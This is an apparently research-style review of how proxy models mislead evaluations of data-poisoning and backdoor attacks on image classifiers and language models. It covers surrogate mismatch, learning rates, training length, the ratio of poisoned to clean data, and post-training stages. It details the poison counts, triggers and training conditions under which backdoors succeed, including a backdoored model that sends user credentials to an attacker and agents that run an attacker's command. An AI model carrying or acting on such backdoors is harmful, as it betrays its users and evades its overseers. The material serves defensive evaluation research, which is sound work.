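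Much of this variation was predictable without poisoning anything. Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean networks and recorded how often each test image was classified correctly over the course of training. Attacks on images that the clean networks often got wrong succeeded 93.83% of the time. For images they classified consistently, the rate fell as low as 47.28% for some of the attacker's chosen classes. A small change to the model is probably enough to misclassify an image near the boundary between two classes, so the poison can work even if it's poorly aligned with the victim's gradients. An evaluator who happens to pick easy targets will overestimate how well the poison transfers.

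In these experiments the attacker knew the victim's architecture and training procedure. Xu and colleagues chose this setting partly because attacks through surrogates "suffer a severe performance drop". They cite the 2021 benchmark for that claim, but the mixed ensembles in *Sleeper Agent* show that the drop can be much smaller. Xu and colleagues' study, revised in September 2026, uses ResNet-18 and VGG-16. Souri and colleagues' victims are also convolutional networks, so their transfer rates should not be applied to vision transformers without a new test.

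### Poison that needs no surrogate

Explicit poison avoids the mismatch because it contains the exact pairing the attacker wants the model to learn, so its gradient points the right way whatever the victim's weights are. Geiping and colleagues observe that if their own attack had no limit on pixel changes, the best poison would be a copy of the target image with the attacker's label, and it would be aligned at every $\theta$.

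He, Xing and colleagues compared architectures directly in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023). They poisoned 0.2% of CIFAR-10, about 100 randomly chosen images, and trained victims from scratch for 200 epochs. A small patch with a changed label had a success rate of 99.9% on ResNet-18 and 99.7% on VGG16. The rates for Blend, the faint overlay, were 89.7% and 81.6%. With 100 images, *Sleeper Agent* reached only 49.76% on ResNet-18, even though its surrogate had the same architecture.

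Some attacks keep the correct labels and still don't use a surrogate model. *Checkerboard* (2026) derives its trigger pattern from a formula and a general assumption about natural images. A fixed trigger on correctly labelled images has to compete with the real features of the class, which already explain the label.

An attack can also depend on a surrogate model when the attacker uses one to choose which images to stamp. *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports that such selection can match the success of random choice with 47% to 75% as many poisoned images, but that the advantage can shrink when the victim's augmentation or training settings differ from the attacker's. In He and colleagues' tests, a different architecture alone didn't remove the advantage. Choosing images with a ResNet-18 surrogate raised Blend's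 success rate by 3.4 points on ResNet-18 and by 4.6 points on VGG16.

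## Learning rate and length of training

A proxy with the same architecture as the victim can still give misleading results if it trains at a different learning rate or for fewer steps. Evaluators may choose a shorter run to use less compute and a lower rate to get steadier results. Whether such a run can stand in for a victim trained to convergence depends on how the loss changes as the steps become larger and more numerous.

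### One step of training

Let $g=\nabla\ell(\theta)$ be the gradient of the training loss and $\ell_{\text{val}}$ the loss on a validation set. Wang and colleagues approximate the change in validation loss after one step at learning rate $\eta$ by

$$\Delta\ell_{\text{val}}\approx-\eta\,\underbrace{\nabla\ell_{\text{val}}\cdot g}_{a}+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\underbrace{g^{\top}Hg}_{b}$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the validation loss. The alignment $a$ is large if a step that fits the training data also helps on the validation set. The curvature $b$ measures how quickly that benefit wears off as the step gets longer. The alignment term grows in proportion to the learning rate and the curvature term with its square, so at a tenth of the rate the first is ten times smaller and the second a hundred times smaller. At very low rates, practically only alignment counts.

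Suppose dataset A has an alignment of 1.0 and a curvature of 40, and dataset B has 0.8 and 10.

| Learning rate | Change in loss with A | Change in loss with B | Better dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.00098 | −0.00080 | A |
| 0.01 | −0.0080 | −0.0075 | A |
| 0.0133 | −0.0098 | −0.0098 | Equal |
| 0.03 | −0.0120 | −0.0195 | B |
| 0.05 | 0 | −0.0275 | B |

The two cross at $\eta = 2(1.0-0.8)/(40-10)\approx 0.0133$. Someone who compared them at a learning rate of 0.01 would choose A, but a victim training at 0.03 would have done better with B.

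The example also shows that very low learning rates can give a misleading ranking. In this approximation, a dataset lowers the loss most at the rate $a/b$, by $a^2/2b$, which is 0.0125 for A and 0.032 for B. B therefore does better if the victim tunes the learning rate to each dataset, but A does better at every rate below 0.0133. The expansion explains why rankings flip, but it gives no reason to expect the ranking at a tiny rate to be the right one.

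### Tiny rates for ranking datasets

Companies compare datasets by training small models on them, all with the same settings, but a separate team later tunes the large model's settings to the chosen dataset. The comparison should therefore aim to predict which dataset will be best after tuning. Wang and colleagues found that small models trained at a tiny learning rate usually rank ordinary pretraining datasets correctly by this standard.

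The study compared 23 data recipes. Ten were different mixtures of the Pile, a large text collection, and three were existing web corpora. Six more mixed text of higher and lower estimated quality, and the last four removed repetitive text with varying strictness. The proxy was a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters, and the target was Pythia-1B, which has a billion. For each recipe, the study tuned the target over six learning rates, four batch sizes and three strengths of weight decay. It took more than 20,000 training runs in total.

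When the proxy trained at a standard learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$, its ranking of the recipes differed greatly from the target's. At a tiny rate, the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, rose above 0.95. The text gives that rate as $10^{-5}$, but the chart of the same comparison gives $10^{-6}$. With GPT2-Large as the target, three proxies had correlations below 0.75 at their standard rates and above 0.92 once the rate fell below $10^{-4}$. At standard rates, a team that took only the proxy's first few choices could end up with a validation loss more than 0.25 higher than the best recipe would have given.

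The ranking of one pair of recipes reversed between two similar learning rates, much as with A and B. At the lower rate, the small GPT-2 did better when trained on DCLM, a filtered web corpus, but at the slightly higher rate it did better when trained on a version of DCLM with stricter removal of repeated phrases.

Training length mattered less at tiny learning rates, where a 70-million-parameter proxy reached a rank correlation above 0.95 after 3,000 of its 11,000 steps. At standard rates, the correlation generally kept improving as training went on. The rankings were worse at every rate after only 1,000 steps, when the learning rate was still rising to its full value. Shortening this warm-up from 2,000 steps to 200 made the early rankings about as good as later ones.

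Another measurement supports the alignment explanation. Wang and colleagues summed the first-order term over the first 2,000 steps of the proxy's training and ranked the recipes by the total. This ranking correlated at about 0.88 with the tuned target's ranking, even at learning rates where the correlation for the proxy's own loss fell below 0.4. The proxy's gradients were still useful at those rates, but the larger steps had distorted the ranking by final loss.

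There is also a proof that, in a wide enough random-feature model, a small learning rate ranks two datasets in the order of the best loss each could achieve. Random-feature models train only a last layer on top of fixed random features. The theorem also requires the rate to be at least $c_0/T$ for a run of $T$ steps, where $c_0$ is a constant. A lower rate requires a longer run, so the theorem doesn't cover a handful of steps at a rate near zero. Wang and colleagues say that their tiny rates converge too slowly to be practical for complete training. For language models, the case for tiny rates rests mainly on the experiments.

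Those experiments all trained models on a single pass through the data. Wang and colleagues leave training over several epochs to future work, so their result may not apply to an image classifier that trains on each poisoned picture 200 times.

### From average loss to a rare trigger

The correlations concern validation loss and scores on standard benchmarks. Wang and colleagues didn't measure any attack success rates.

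The expansion itself carries over to backdoors. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ be the loss on triggered inputs when the target behaviour counts as the correct answer, and let a share $p$ of each batch be poison. The first-order change in the attacker's loss is then

$$-\eta\Big[(1-p)\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\cdot g_{\text{clean}}+p\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\cdot g_{\text{poison}}\Big]$$

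When 0.1% of the training data is poisoned, the poison's contribution is multiplied by 0.001. Even a slight conflict between the clean data and the attacker's goal can cancel it, unless the poison's gradients are much larger. Differences between whole pretraining corpora aren't scaled down this way, because every document contributes to them.

A tiny learning rate may also leave the model too undertrained to show any backdoor. The 125-million-parameter proxy trains for about 19,000 steps, and its optimiser, AdamW, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. If every step goes in the same direction, a weight can move about 0.02 over the whole run at $10^{-6}$, compared with nearly 6 at $3\times10^{-4}$. A network that has changed so little from its random starting weights is unlikely to reproduce an attacker's command word for word, so strong and weak poison sets would probably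 all have an ASR of zero. An evaluator could then rank them only by the probability of the target text, and would have to check that this ranking matches the ranking by ASR in fully trained victims.

Tiny learning rates also reduced the variation between training seeds. This helps in ranking datasets because it takes fewer runs to get a stable ranking. For backdoors, however, evaluators also need to know how much results vary between seeds. If they rely on a proxy whose results barely vary, they could miss a spread as wide as the one Hu and colleagues found with the file-path trigger.

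Lachnit and Karame (2025), in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning*, measured backdoor success at different learning rates, though in a different kind of training. In federated learning, many clients each train a copy of the model on their own data, and a server combines their updates. The attacker controls some of the clients, including how they train. In the published tests of one attack, A3FL, the honest clients' learning rate dropped suddenly just as the attack began. Lachnit and Karame reran the attack with that rate fixed at 0.02. Backdoor success after the attack ended fell by about 42%, and the number of rounds for which it stayed above 50% fell by up to 79%. Accuracy on clean inputs also dropped, by up to 9.7%. By tuning the honest clients' settings more carefully, they reduced how long the backdoor lasted by 98.6% and lost only 2.9 points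 of clean accuracy.

An unusual learning rate made A3FL look stronger than it was, but this doesn't mean that a higher rate protects a single victim who trains on poisoned data. Such a victim normally uses one learning rate for clean and poisoned examples, so raising it enlarges the steps from both. In federated learning, the honest clients can take larger steps while the attacker's steps stay the same size.

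### One more epoch or a full run

Infusion, the triggerless attack by Rosser and colleagues, provides evidence on training length. Each CIFAR-10 experiment has four steps:

1. Train a small ResNet on 45,000 images for ten epochs.
2. Use influence functions to pick the 100 training images that work most strongly against the target class.
3. Adjust their pixels in the direction that should raise the target class's probability the most, according to the influence estimate.
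4. Return to the checkpoint from epoch 9 and train one more epoch on the altered dataset.

This single epoch of retraining raised top-class predictions from 10% to 37% across the 2,000 experiments. The target's log-odds rose by an average of 5.14, which multiplies the odds by about 170. That would raise a class's probability from 0.1% to about 15%.

In a smaller comparison, with 50 experiments per method, random noise of the same size had almost no effect. Infusion also did better than replacing a single training image with a mislabelled copy of the target image. Replacing all 100 chosen images with such copies, the same number that Infusion altered, generally worked better than Infusion.

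They then started the retraining earlier, in stages, from epoch 9 back to epoch 0, which means training all ten epochs from scratch. The effect generally shrank as the retraining got longer. The paper charts the decline but doesn't state the values, so the 37% can't be converted into a success rate for full retraining. The 37% is probably too high for a victim that trains from scratch.

The attack gets weaker in the full run even though the network sees each altered image ten times, compared with once in the short run, so a lack of exposure to the poison doesn't explain the decline. Rosser and colleagues suggest that longer training gives the model more opportunity to recover from the poison. A run that starts earlier can also end up farther from the finished weights they used for their influence estimate. The experiment changes the length of training and the distance from those weights together,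 so it can't separate their effects.

The results for language were weak even with short retraining. One experiment used a small transformer that encrypts text with a Caesar cipher, shifting each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The goal of the attack was to make it apply the wrong shift. In one example with a 29-letter alphabet, the wrong shift gained 2.24 in log-probability relative to the right one, but the model's preference for the right shift hardly weakened. The experimenters also gave the attacker an unrealistic advantage by altering the model's internal representations of the training text, rather than having to find real characters that would have the same effect.

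The other experiment used an 8-million-parameter model trained on 2.12 million simple children's stories. Rosser and colleagues tried to make the model write one animal's name where another belonged, such as "cat" for "bee". They changed about 19 tokens in each of 100 stories and repeated the last 1,000 training steps. The intended animal gained more probability than the eight non-target animals, but it rarely overtook the correct one.

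That short run also favored the attacker by concentrating the poison. The 100 poisoned stories made up 0.16% of the 64,000 in the retrained segment but only 0.005% of the whole corpus, so training on the whole corpus would dilute them about 33 times more. Any partial retraining that puts the whole poison set into a short stretch of data can have this effect, so the evaluator should report both shares. Rosser and colleagues conclude that there is no good evidence that current attacks of this kind would survive full pretraining or the stages after it.

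### Effects that fade and effects that grow

Infusion's small edits work through predicted shifts in the weights. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (September 2026) compares that kind of influence with openly changing what the model learns from an example, and follows both through supervised fine-tuning. This study also has no trigger. It studies abstention, meaning the model declines to answer questions that have no reliable answer.

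The researchers fine-tuned four open models with between one and seven billion parameters on 64,000 examples. They used influence functions to choose 1,600 of these, or 2.5%, from either end of the ranking. The "helpful" end contains examples that should strengthen abstention if they count for more in training, and the "harmful" end those that should weaken it. They then did one of four things to the chosen examples:

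- delete them
- double their weight in the loss
- replace their answers with abstentions
- replace their answers with statements of willingness to comply.

Each run started from the same base model and used the same data order. The researchers measured abstention at several points during training.

Deleting and reweighting had weak effects, which sometimes went in the wrong direction. Changing the weight to other values didn't produce a consistent pattern. Rewriting worked much better, as the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained shows:

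| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

A short run could have ranked the helpful and harmful sets in the wrong order, even with the right model and learning rate, because their effects appeared at different times. Rewriting the helpful examples often caused a large shift near the start of training, which then faded. The effect of rewriting the harmful ones tended to appear more slowly and could still be growing late in training. In three of the four models, the harmful set had the larger effect in the table above.

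A second comparison in the same study shows a similar reversal. The researchers also chose examples by how strongly the model's internal activity marked them as unanswerable. Rewriting these to discourage abstention had a stronger effect at first than rewriting examples chosen by influence, but the advantage didn't last.

Rewritten answers, like explicit poison, openly show the behaviour the model should learn. Their persistence fits the pattern in image classifiers, where explicit poison usually survives full training. The safety tests in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* suggest that the new content mattered more than the choice of examples. On one set of harmful requests with jailbreaks, OLMo2-7B had a safety score of 0.79. Replacing the answers in helpful examples with statements of compliance lowered the score to 0.33, and doing the same with random examples lowered it to 0.35. Doubling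 the weight of examples without changing them left it at about 0.78 or 0.79.

The study rewrote at least 1.25% of the training examples, a much larger share than in most attacks on language models, and the model didn't have to link the behaviour to a rare phrase. Its fixed data order also removed one source of variation between runs. The study is good evidence that the ranking of two interventions can change during training, but a backdoor's effect may grow or fade at a different speed.

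### Backdoors that are already in the weights

Earlier work on learning rates mostly concerned a different attack, in which the attacker publishes a pretrained model containing a backdoor and the victim fine-tunes it on clean data. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, planted such backdoors in BERT and tested them after fine-tuning on film reviews, toxic posts and spam. At their usual learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, attack success rates ranged from 91.9% to 100% across target labels. Attack success fell considerably at higher learning rates. High learning rates could also hurt performance on clean inputs, which limits their use as a defence.

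The effect was smaller in VGGNet, an image network. On one traffic-sign task, the attack success rate did drop to zero at large learning rates, but only because the network had failed to learn the task.

Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, fine-tuned backdoored BERT models on film reviews at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, five times the rate they had used to plant the backdoors. With two earlier attacks, the trigger then changed the labels of only 12% and 18% of the reviews it should have affected, compared with 8.9% for a clean model, so little of either backdoor was left. Li and colleagues observed that fine-tuning mostly changes the upper layers of the network, where these attacks had put most of the backdoor. Their own attack also trained the lower layers to respond to the trigger, and it still changed 56.5% of labels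 after fine-tuning.

The task also matters, so there is no single learning rate above which fine-tuning removes a backdoor. In a spam-detection test at $5\times10^{-5}$, the two earlier attacks still had success rates of 82% and 85%.

These results concern fine-tuning a backdoored model on clean data, rather than training on poisoned data. When fine-tuning starts, the backdoor already works, so the attacker's loss is near a minimum and its gradient is close to zero. This makes the first-order term in the expansion tiny and leaves mostly the curvature term, which is positive near a minimum and grows with the square of the learning rate. Because the clean data contain nothing that would restore the backdoor, larger steps tend to damage it.

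When a victim trains on poisoned data, the model starts without the backdoor, and the gradient from the poisoned examples moves it towards the backdoor. A higher learning rate can therefore help the model learn the backdoor sooner, at least until the curvature term dominates. The 2021 results are about forgetting backdoors, so they don't show that a high learning rate protects a victim who trains on poisoned data. They do apply if the victim later fine-tunes the poisoned model on clean data, in which case the proxy's fine-tuning on clean data needs to use the victim's learning rate.

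## The clean data around the poison

To save compute, an evaluator can train a proxy on a small sample of the victim's data, or on the poison set alone. Either way, the poison has less clean data around it than in the victim's training set. Large experiments on language models found that the amount of clean data had little effect on the backdoor over a wide range, and in some fine-tuning experiments the backdoor appeared only once researchers added clean data. A proxy trained with less clean data may therefore not overstate how strong the backdoor will be in the victim.

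### 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues' main experiment tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for making good use of compute. That came to about 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual number of tokens, to vary the amount of clean data while keeping the model size the same. For each of the eight set-ups, they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random, with three training seeds.

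The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every model size with 250, where success meant a 50-point rise in perplexity. The poisoned share of the training data was a poor predictor of success, because the 100 documents that failed in the smallest model made up about 0.0014% of its tokens, almost nine times the share that succeeded in the largest.

A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to change how the model responds to the trigger. Poisoned documents all push that response in the same direction, so their effects add up. Souly and colleagues suggest that the attack's success depends on the number of successive training steps that include poison. A hundred poisoned examples produce one update if they are all in one batch, but ten if they are spread over ten batches. In experiments that resumed training of the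 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and taught it to switch from English to German, the frequency of poisoned batches made little difference for a given number of poisoned examples. But when each of those batches contained a higher share of poison, the model needed more poisoned examples in total.

In another test, they started from three Pythia checkpoints, taken after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the 143,000 training batches, and used the same learning rate for all three. Each reached a high attack success rate after four batches of pure poison, so a long history of clean training didn't protect the model. This test only covers clean data that comes before the poison. In their fine-tuning experiments, enough clean training after the poison brought the success rate close to zero.

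The fine-tuning experiments also varied the dataset size directly. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them, on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The formula they fitted to the results is

$$\mathrm{ASR} \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

for $k$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$. By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000 and about 34 out of 100,000. The exact formula shouldn't be taken too seriously, since others would fit about as well. With GPT-3.5-turbo and the language-switching backdoor, success passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes, again from 1,000 to 100,000.

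### Limits of the count rule

The figure of 250 poisoned documents applies to one target behaviour, producing gibberish. Gibberish is easy to learn, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poison. With 2,500 documents, the lowest budget that Hu and colleagues tried, the backdoor for running the attacker's command worked on 0.1% of prompts after pretraining and at most 1.4% after later training, even with 32 attempts per prompt. These low rates may be partly because the poison described the behaviour instead of demonstrating it. Souly and colleagues also tested no models larger than 13 billion parameters. Their larger models trained on more data, so greater susceptibility in those models could have offset some of the poison's dilution. However, their runs with half and double the data suggest that dilution had little effect.

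A number of poisoned examples that is barely enough for a backdoor can be too small in a larger dataset. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. A backdoor made with 300 poisoned images was about equally strong in datasets of 50,000 to 3 million images. One made with 75 kept its strength in datasets of up to 1 million but was weaker at 2 and 3 million. Carlini and Terzis measured strength by how similar the model's representations of images carrying the trigger patch became, because measuring success rates at every size would have taken too many training runs. Keeping the poisoned share constant can also mislead. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' image benchmark, one attack looked far weaker when the dataset was shrunk with the share held at 1%.

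*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately in 161 fine-tuning runs of Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba. The trigger was a year in the system date, and the target behaviour was an extra command that sent the user's credentials to the attacker. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% attack success rate, even when the poison made up 49% of the data. Runs with about 1,000 or more often reached it. Near that threshold, results depended heavily on the seed. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned examples and 2,386 clean ones had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

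The clean data mostly affected the false-trigger rate. Among runs that reached 90% attack success, the median false-trigger rate was 94% with 795 clean examples and 0.3% with 3,181. With too little clean data, the model learned to send the credentials almost every time, whatever the date. A proxy model trained with the same shortage would have a high attack success rate even though it had hardly learned a backdoor.

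### A backdoor that needs clean data

In those runs, the model learned the target behaviour even when clean data was scarce. However, *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found cases in which a model trained on the poison alone showed almost none of the target behaviour. Its main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's outputs acquires that model's traits from apparently unrelated data. Subliminal learning works when both models start from the same weights.

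Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contain the name but no German. The original model, without the instruction, wrote clean lists for users with other names or no name. They then fine-tuned new copies of Qwen3-8B and asked them ordinary questions, such as a request for a short story. The trigger was "Michael", and the target behaviour was answering in German.

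| Fine-tuning data | German answers to Michael |
|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned examples, ten epochs | 0% |
| The same 5,000, for as many steps as the mixture below | 0% |
| 100,000 poisoned examples | At most 4.0% |
| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples | 72.0% |

The middle rows rule out the extra training steps as the explanation. On prompts with other names or no name, the model trained on the mixture never answered in German. The backdoor didn't require repeated examples either. Models that saw each of 50,000 poisoned and a million clean examples only once answered Michael in German 84% of the time.

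With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the attack success rate was 0% without poison, rose to 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and returned to 0% when all of them were. In a second set of runs, the success rate was only 36.7% at 30% poison and was highest at 35% poison, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact peak.

An image experiment produced the same effect without subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues took a small network that could already classify handwritten digits and fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. The data also included correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without that patch. When they put the patch on new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. After the same training with 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 mixed in, it classified 60.5% of the patched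 digits as 7, but at most 0.3% of test digits without the patch.

Every run had 1,500 steps, so the network saw each poisoned image about 38 times without the clean images and about 8 times with them. Adding the clean images strengthened the backdoor even though the network trained less on the poison. Adding 9,000 more 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s in place of those images lowered the attack success rate to 6.2%, so extra data in general didn't cause the increase.

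The effect was smaller for a harmful behaviour. The poison consisted of answers that cheated on their grading criteria, under a system prompt that asked for cheating. Under the same prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers to other questions were misaligned. This rose to 15.7% when clean examples made up 80% of the data. The untrained model's rate was 4.3%.

### Trigger or task

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression on two features: the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and the trigger. The two always occur together in the poison, so the poisoned data can't show which of them should produce the behaviour.

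Let $b_{\text{task}}$ and $b_{\text{trig}}$ be how much of the behaviour the model attributes to each, with 1 as the full amount. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, training minimises

$$n_p(1-b_{\text{task}}-b_{\text{trig}})^2+(q\,n_c+a)\,b_{\text{task}}^2+c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2$$

The first term is the error on the poisoned examples, which contain both features. Clean examples contain only the task and should show none of the behaviour, so they penalise $b_{\text{task}}$. The factor $q$ measures how closely they resemble the poison, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same prompts without the trigger. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent the model's tendency to stay close to its original weights. Because a task takes up the whole prompt and a name is only one word, changing the response to the task requires a smaller change in the weights. This makes $a$ much smaller than $c$.

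The solution for the trigger is

$$b_{\text{trig}}=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

Take $n_p = 5{,}000$ and $q=1$, with the paper's illustrative values of $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$. Adding up the contributions of whichever features a test prompt contains gives:

| Test prompt | No clean data | 100,000 clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger, different task | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| Trigger, same task | 0.99 | 0.77 |
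| No trigger, same task | 0.96 | 0.01 |

Without clean data, the model learns to associate the poisoned behavior almost entirely with the task rather than the trigger. Tests on a different task, as in the German experiment, then find no backdoor. On the same task, the model misbehaves with or without the trigger, much like Pallakonda and colleagues' runs with few clean examples. The digit network showed both effects when trained without clean 0s to 4s. It rarely responded to the patch on other digits, but it classified 83.5% of unpatched 0s to 4s, and nearly all patched ones, as 7s.

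Clarke and colleagues also examined the internal activity of two of the German models. In one trained only on poison, the activity had shifted slightly towards German both for Michael and for other names. In one trained on the mixture, the shift was about six times as large for Michael and small for the others. This fits the regression. However, the regression also predicts that poison alone will never work, yet Gemma-3-4b-it, an open model from Google, learned to answer Michael in German from 50,000 poisoned examples without clean data, and with 200,000 it did so every time. The equations also leave out the choice of optimiser, but Gemma never learned the behaviour when trained with plain SGD instead of AdamW.

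### Which clean data produce the effect

The most effective clean examples have the same task and format as the poison but lack the trigger and the behaviour. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German rate was 0%. When they replaced only half, the model answered in German 28.4% of the time with one source of answers and 10.4% with another, compared with 33.6% when they replaced none. Gemma still reached 38% to 46% with lists of random integers as the clean data, compared with 88% to 98% with lists from the original model, so the format alone provided some of the contrast.

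In another experiment, the poison paired Michael's requests for a bird species with names from the 1830s that are no longer in use, and the target behaviour was answering other questions like someone from the 19th century. Modern names for the same birds worked best as clean data, with an attack success rate of 60.1% for Qwen3-8B. Names of other modern birds gave 41.0%, and general instructions gave almost zero. These rates are probably too high because the judge model was lenient. Of 220 accepted answers from the Gemma version that were checked manually, only 55.5% showed a coherent 19th-century persona.

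General instructions did raise the misalignment rate in the experiment with cheating answers, where ordinary requests are closer to the poisoned task. The rate was 9.7% with Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and 15.7% with the original clean data. With school mathematics problems it was 6.0%, no higher than with the poison alone.

Some poison works without clean data. Clarke and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B only on openly bad financial advice, and it became misaligned. When they put a trigger on the bad advice and added general instructions, the model was misaligned only on prompts with the trigger. An evaluator who tests poison alone is therefore most likely to miss a backdoor when the target behaviour differs from what the poisoned examples show.

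### What a proxy should hold fixed

The findings on poison counts and on homeopathic learning are compatible, because Souly and colleagues' models always trained on text that contrasted with the poison. Even their poisoned documents contain ordinary text before the trigger. In the Llama experiments, every poisoned request had a counterpart in the data, a harmful request without the trigger followed by a refusal. The regression also predicts that once there is enough contrast, adding more will barely matter. For 5,000 poisoned examples, $b_{\text{trig}}$ is 0.73 with 20,000 clean examples, 0.76 with 100,000 and 0.77 with an unlimited number. In that limit it equals $1/(1+c/n_p)$, which depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data.

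A proxy trained on less data than the victim can't preserve both the count and the share, and each compromise can hide something different.

| Proxy's training data | What it can hide |
|---|---|
| The poison alone | A backdoor that needs contrast, or the victim's low false-trigger rate |
| A random tenth of the poisoned dataset | A backdoor that needs more poisoned examples than the sample contains |
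| All the poison, with fewer clean examples of the same kind | The weakening of a borderline attack in the full dataset |
| All the poison, with generic clean data | A backdoor that needs closely matched contrast |

The sampling error in the second row can be large. If the victim has 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples, a random tenth of them keeps the poisoned share exactly the same, but $b_{\text{trig}}$ in the regression falls from 0.76 to 0.24.

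It is usually better to keep the full poison count and draw the clean data from the victim's own dataset. But random sampling may leave too few clean examples that resemble the poison. If a million clean examples include 1,000 that closely resemble it, a 1% sample will contain about ten of them. The evaluator should keep all 1,000 and downsample only the rest. If doubling the remaining clean data changes the attack success rate or the false-trigger rate, the proxy doesn't have enough of it.

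The number of poisoned examples per batch also affects the result. With 500 poisoned examples and batches of 128, Clarke and colleagues' two runs peaked at 10% and 24% German answers with 25,000 clean examples, but at 0% and 2% with 200,000, when most batches contained no poison. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the rate didn't collapse even with 400,000 clean ones. Batch size alone could change the outcome. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples, every run with batches of 16, 32 or 64 stayed at 0%, while two of the three runs with batches of 256 reached 24%. A proxy that uses smaller batches to fit on one processor could therefore show no backdoor even when trained on exactly the victim's data.

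## Model size and later training stages

Evaluators often test a backdoor on a model smaller than the victim, or on one that has finished pretraining but not the later stages that turn it into an assistant or agent. Hu and colleagues measured the effect of both shortcuts in one set of experiments. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from random weights on the same 100 billion tokens of web text with 0.1% poison. They then trained each model on clean data to work as a command-line agent.

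### From pretraining to a finished agent

The clean training had three stages. Supervised fine-tuning used about 144,000 examples, nearly half of them terminal tasks. Preference training used about 9,400 pairs of better and worse answers to make the model's conversation safer. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for solving 200 shell tasks. Hu and colleagues measured Pass@32 (success in at least one of 32 attempts) after each stage. The averages over three seeds were:

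| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Finished agent | Range over seeds, finished agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.5% to 30.6% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 24.4% to 83.5% |
| File path | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 87.9% to 96.7% |
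| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.0% to 3.6% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.3% to 9.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 3.8% to 20.0% |

With the file-path trigger, the middle model's attack success rate was 2.9% after pretraining and 51.9% at the end of training. An evaluator who measured only after pretraining would have underestimated the final rate and wrongly ranked the smallest model above the middle one.

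Hu and colleagues attribute the low early rates to the test format. The prompts use the agent's chat format, which a freshly pretrained model hasn't been trained on and the attacker's documents didn't use. These models also score close to zero on harmless shell tasks in the same format, which supports the explanation. Fine-tuning teaches the model to answer a request with a command, and the association it learned in pretraining can then affect its answers. However, one 4-billion-parameter model reached 85% straight after pretraining, so the unfamiliar format doesn't always keep the rate low.

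Skipping the later stages saves very little compute. According to the published training times, pretraining the largest model took 72 processor-days, and the three later stages together took about four. Supervised fine-tuning alone took 2.6 processor-days, and testing the model after that stage would have given nearly the same result as testing it after all three.

The poison almost certainly caused these results, because clean models never produced the attacker's command at any stage with either trigger. The poisoned models were otherwise normal. At 4 billion parameters, they averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

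However, the two triggers were tested on different tasks. The file paths appear in requests to set up a machine, where downloading and running a script is a plausible step. The rare string appears in a block of context next to an unrelated shell task, and Hu and colleagues removed tasks that involved downloading or installing anything. Some of the gap between the triggers may therefore come from how well the attacker's command fits the request.

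### What the small models got right

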